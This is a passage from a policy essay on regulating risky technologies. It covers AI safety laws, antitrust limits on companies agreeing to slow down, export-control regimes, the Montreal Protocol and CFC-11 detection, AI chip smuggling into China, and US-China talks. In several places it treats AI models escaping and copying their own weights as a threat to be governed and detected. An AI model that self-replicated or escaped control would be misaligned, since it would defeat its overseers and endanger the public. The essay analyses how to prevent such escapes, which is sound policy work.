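| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January, no known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission able to fine these developers since August, no known fine |
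| EU code of practice | Follow detailed procedures, if the company signs | None of its own | Helps the Commission judge compliance with the Act |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing (it invites companies to submit models for review) | None | Nothing to enforce |

The EU AI Act's incident reporting rule may not cover a model that has escaped but not yet hurt anyone, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The code is clearer and calls for companies that sign it to report within five days if a model copies its own weights out. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes an incident in May 2026 that OpenAI did not report, possibly because the scope of the duty was uncertain.

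Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, created the first federal review of the most advanced models. It invites companies to submit a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Liu reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and that some critics called it toothless. In October, after more incidents, the president's AI task force announced that all developers must report and fix incidents immediately.

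The size of the penalties matters as much as the wording. Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would gain $50 million by skipping a safeguard and releasing a model early. A single $1 million penalty would not deter it even if discovery were certain. The European maximum would be $600 million, which would deter it if the chance of discovery and punishment were above one in twelve. California could charge several violations, but it would need more than 50 to exceed the gain. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would override the state laws for three years.

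### Agreements among competitors

Companies that fear a race could agree to slow down, but US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Arguing that such an agreement improves safety is a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that the law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful.

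On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies on behalf of paying users nationwide. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules.

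The case looks fairly weak if it rests mainly on public statements, because praising a rival's essay is not obviously a deal to delay products. A signed pact with dates and limits would be much easier to challenge in court, yet some public officials want one. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), posted two weeks before the lawsuit, called on AI companies to negotiate a joint "pacing framework" that third parties could verify.

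Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the companies could begin without one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

Hawley's concern is reasonable, but the government can supervise companies that receive an exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets it sponsor and supervise voluntary agreements between companies, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials used the Act in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. An agreement between AI companies to run the same test for self-copying would also restrict competition far less than an agreement to postpone new models.

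### How much further to go

A law that slowed every company would remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Amodei argued in June 2026 that laws like California's had been a good start but that AI now needed binding rules like those for aircraft. In November he returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, list the main proposals:

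- mandatory risk assessments and independent audits
- outside evaluators working inside AI companies
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one
- government power to block training or releases

The wait would help enforce a rule against uncontrolled replication by giving evaluators time to look for self-copying before a model helped build a more capable successor. But a model can be stolen, or escape, during the wait. The power to block training matters more, because it could stop a dangerous model from existing.

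Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. AIAIAI.FYI reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture. Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks President Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

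The charge has some merit. If audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. Legislators could exempt small developers, as California does for most of SB 53's duties. The wait and the power to block training would most affect the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic. Self-interest may well have shaped the details, but it does not easily explain why a company would ask for a regulator that could stop its own products.

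A better argument for keeping soft law is that nobody yet knows which rules to write. Anthropic (2026) admitted in a June policy paper that the discipline of evaluating and governing advanced AI "is young". Any organisation can start or amend a voluntary programme, and *Soft law 2.0* considers this flexibility its main advantage. A statute may be out of date before it passes. Jacobstein wanted the least restrictive laws that would work, with soft law as a first line of defence. Amodei objected to relying on volunteers, arguing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". That is a strong reply if one violator is enough to cause a disaster, though even a law does not ensure universal compliance.

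Congress may become more willing to act. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects for AI legislation to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, though the White House may still resist.

Liu suggests that the government can use its budgets and contracts to make soft law more binding without waiting for Congress. The federal computer security framework began in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2017 the White House gave agencies 90 days to explain how they were applying it, and those that did badly risked losing part of their technology budgets. Contractors followed the framework because they wanted government business. By contrast, President Obama's 2012 proposals on consumer privacy stayed voluntary. Enforcing them required a statute because the government had no such leverage over most of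 the companies involved, and no member of Congress sponsored a 2015 draft bill.

Two cases are not much evidence, and privacy was a more divisive subject. Still, the government buys a lot of AI, so it could require its suppliers to submit models for review and follow their published frameworks. A company that earned $2 billion a year from federal contracts would then risk losing far more than a $1 million fine. The threat of losing contracts would not affect developers that had no government customers or gave their model weights away.

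## Reaching laboratories in other countries

A $1 million fine or a lost government contract has little effect on a laboratory with no offices or customers in the country that imposes it. If the laboratory's own government has not adopted the rule, other governments can refuse to sell the laboratory equipment, penalize its country for staying outside an agreement, or try to oblige its government to pass a law.

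### Why a country might host forbidden work

Suppose a company offers $200 million a year to any country that will host a laboratory banned elsewhere. The laboratory has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost the world $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion a year. A country that would suffer 1% of the damage expects to lose $100 million a year, so it gains by accepting, while one that would suffer 20% expects to lose $2 billion and should refuse. Small countries therefore have the strongest incentive to host, even if everyone agrees about the danger.

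Some researchers go where the rules are looser, as Martin Cline did in 1980. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, announced the birth of a boy with DNA from three people. US regulators had not approved the technique, so Zhang's team implanted the embryo in Mexico, where he said there were "no rules". AI developers can also move their work. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips that they could not legally buy at home. They planned to take the models back to China.

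These are single cases, and a broader study suggests that relocation has limits. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) compared the field with similar ones and found that American follow-on research fell 35–40% below the expected level but recovered within a few years. Scientists at leading American universities drove much of the recovery, often with foreign partners, and most of them apparently found other money or collaborators without emigrating.

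Work on a mirror bacterium would be harder to move to another country than work on an embryo, because it would need a large team and perhaps $500 million or more. Cuéllar and colleagues therefore want as many funders as possible, especially the largest, to refuse to pay for it. They warn that researchers could otherwise find a more willing funder.

### Export control groups

Governments that sell sensitive equipment sometimes agree on a common list of goods and then control them through their own export laws. The agreement is not legally binding, but a company that breaks one of these laws can be prosecuted.

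Seven governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its members have agreed to refuse almost all sales of complete rockets that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. The Australia Group, founded in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, covers chemicals, germs and the equipment for making weapons from them. If one member refuses a sale, the others have agreed to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This makes it harder for a buyer refused by one member to buy from another.

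The missile regime had some early success. Argentina was developing the Condor II missile with money from Egypt and Iraq and technology from European companies. It gave up the project in the early 1990s, after suppliers tightened their controls and the United States applied heavy pressure. Argentina also had a new democratic government and large debts, so the export controls were not the only cause. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry concluded in a 2003 study that the regime had delayed many programmes and helped to end some, but could not stop determined states.

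Those states mostly found a supplier outside the regime or learned to make the technology themselves. North Korea copied Soviet Scud missiles it had obtained from Egypt, then sold missiles to Iran, Syria and Pakistan. Russia had arranged to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them, but under American pressure it agreed in 1993 to supply only finished engines. India flew its own version successfully in 2014. When European governments restricted exports of chemicals in the 1980s, Iraq built plants to make some of them.

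A twenty-year delay is valuable if people use the time to prepare. But someone building a replicator needs a supplier only once, so a supplier group for mirror building blocks would have to start before anyone made a mirror bacterium.

### Making outsiders pay

Members of the Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, agreed to stop buying ozone-damaging chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later to stop selling to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

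Suppose a country earns $300 million a year by exporting refrigerators and would save $100 million a year by staying outside the treaty. If members buy 20% of its exports, staying out costs it $60 million, so it stays out. Once members buy half, staying out costs $150 million and the country does better to join. Each new member enlarges the market closed to nonmembers and increases the pressure on them to join.

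South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars with air conditioning, joined in 1992 partly for this reason. China and India wanted help with the cost of new technology, and joined after richer members created a fund to pay for it. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade restrictions much of the credit, but cheap substitutes and the fund clearly helped too, and no experiment can separate their effects.

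The method depends on members having something to withhold. Mirror bacteria have no products to boycott, so members would have to restrict other trade with a country that allowed the bacteria, perhaps by refusing all its biotechnology exports. That would hurt members' own companies and might break other trade agreements. Members would have more leverage over AI because most countries need imported chips.

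### The illegal CFC-11

Not everyone complied, even though every country was a member. Members had agreed to end production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Its concentration in the air should then have fallen steadily as old foam released less of it. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that somebody was releasing roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year.

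Investigators from a campaign group contacted Chinese foam companies, and staff at 18 of them admitted using the banned gas. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with models of the wind, and traced about 7,000 tonnes a year, at least 40–60% of the global rise, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Other regions had too few monitoring stations to locate the rest. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal production sites, and global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019.

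The scientists could detect the violation without entering a factory because CFC-11 has no natural source and lasts about fifty years. It mixes through the atmosphere, so a station in Hawaii can register a leak in China. The scientists also knew what to expect from decades of earlier measurements.

The proteins of an escaped mirror bacterium would be as unnatural as CFC-11, but nobody has a worldwide network to look for them. The enzymes that laboratories use to copy and read DNA in sewage do not work on mirror DNA, so ordinary monitoring would probably miss the bacterium.

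Time is a bigger problem. If 1,000 escaped cells doubled once a day, they would number about a million billion after 40 days. They would weigh only about a kilogram, and would be very hard to find if spread over a whole region. Scientists took more than five years to report the extra CFC-11, but that delay was tolerable because emissions stopped when the factories did, whereas closing a laboratory would not stop bacteria that had already escaped. An escaped copy of an AI would leave no chemical trace.

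### A duty to legislate

The UN Security Council tried a more direct approach in April 2004, shortly after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology through a network of companies in several countries, some of which had weak export laws. Resolution 1540 required every state to prohibit private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the related materials. The Council's fifteen members adopted it on behalf of all 191 UN members of the time, and it bound even countries that had never signed the relevant treaties.

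More than 180 governments have since sent at least one report on their laws, but the Council's committee has repeatedly found large gaps, particularly in controls on biological materials. Some governments have few specialists or more urgent problems. A country can also copy a model law without training its customs officers to recognise equipment such as fermenters. The committee offers help but does not investigate or prosecute violations.

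The resolution would presumably cover a terrorist group that built a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but it would not clearly cover a company that built one for medicine and might release it by accident. It also does not restrict AI models. The Council could pass a broader resolution, but China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France can each veto one, so the countries that host most of the leading AI developers could block any rules they opposed.

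### Chips that went to China anyway

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Although the controls are meant to keep the United States ahead in AI and are not a safety rule, they are the largest recent test of whether suppliers can restrain developers whose own government opposes the restriction.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. This would be about a third of China's total, and enough for 66 of the 10,000-chip sites described earlier. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Prosecutors and journalists have described diversions, many unproved in court, equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. If those cases were all true and made up 80% of the smuggling, the total would be about 375,000, but if they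 made up only 10%, it would be about 3 million.

Trade figures give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Like the CFC-11 measurements, these figures show a gap between the official account and what arrived, although differences in how countries record trade could explain part of it.

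The smuggling methods were fairly simple. In March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues, who had allegedly sent servers through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, forged documents and set up dummy equipment to satisfy auditors (BISI, *AI Chip Smuggling*). C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities were also still acquiring restricted chips. Sellers in China can advertise such chips openly because reselling them is legal there (Epoch AI). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national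 security*, 2026).

Chinese developers have options besides smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's supply at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents and attributes most of it to Chinese chipmakers and to foreign computers that Chinese companies use remotely. The Commerce Department tried to restrict remote use with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Most sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the government considers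 these five countries a "higher-than-normal risk" for diversion.

The threshold for remote use is about 760 H100s. That many chips would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, but they could easily run copies of a finished model. The rule also formally removed a control on exporting model weights, which the government had stopped enforcing in 2025. That control would have been more relevant to uncontrolled replication.

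Even so, the controls have had some effect. Smuggled chips cost more, and smugglers cannot easily ask the manufacturer for repairs. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. A rule that allowed for some violations could still work despite evasion on that scale, but a rule against uncontrolled replication could not.

### What the United States and China have said

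The Future of Life Institute grades nine leading developers in its index. Five are American, three are Chinese and one, Mistral, is French. The American and Chinese governments could therefore regulate eight of the nine, which is a much easier starting point than the ozone negotiators had.

The leaders of the United States and China met twice in the autumn of 2026. Before talks in Washington on 24 September, President Trump said of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But Xi Jinping called for safeguards at the same summit (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Officials had meanwhile held the two countries' first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Two days later the governments announced a channel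 for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again said he wanted AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on basic limits but does not specify any. The clearest result was a shared view that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in comments quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).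 Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work.

None of these statements forbids developers from building a model that can copy itself. The incident channel might still be useful, because one government could warn the other about an escaped model before it spread to computers in both countries. That would depend on the first government being willing to admit an embarrassing failure quickly.

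Published models make an agreement between two governments less effective. Several Chinese companies and some Western ones let anyone download their models' weights. Once a capable model is public, thousands of users in countries that never joined the talks could let it copy itself. With that many users, a violation can become likely even if each user is very unlikely to commit one. Export controls offer little help, since even the abandoned American control on weights exempted published ones. An agreement would have to require testing models before publication.

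### Who would bear the cost of a treaty?

The Foresight Guidelines never took an agreed position on a treaty. Jacobstein feared that an overly restrictive one would put only the "rule-following nations" at a technological, economic and military disadvantage, and terrorists would not sign any treaty. He also thought a treaty might avoid an unnecessary arms race, and that better sensors might make compliance easier to verify, at least when the inspectors had more advanced technology than the people they inspected.

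His fear applies much more to molecular manufacturing and AI than to mirror bacteria, because a country would lose almost nothing by giving up mirror bacteria on its own.

Suppose slowing AI development would cost each of two countries $30 billion, and each would gain $50 billion in safety, but only if both slowed down. A country that acts alone loses $30 billion, as Jacobstein feared. If both act, each gains a net $20 billion. They could solve this problem with a treaty that takes effect only when both have joined. The Montreal Protocol, for example, could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it restricted.

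The clause does not deal with cheating. If a country could gain $40 billion by racing ahead while the other slowed down, it would do better to join and then cheat, so the treaty would also need inspections and penalties. Negotiators can also set the entry condition too high. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has still not come into force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, and several have refused.

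Scher and Thiergart mention an alternative that needs no treaty, at least for a while. If strict export controls and very good security for model weights preserved the American lead, the US government could regulate the most advanced AI through domestic law. The smuggling figures make this look optimistic, and this approach would leave China with no reason to cooperate. However, Scher and Thiergart also point out that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that a verification agreement must include.

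The United States could use chip sales more like the Montreal Protocol used trade, by selling only to countries that accept inspections. In December 2025 it decided to let China buy the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, apparently without asking for any safety commitment in return. Access to American chips will be worth less to China as Chinese companies make better ones.
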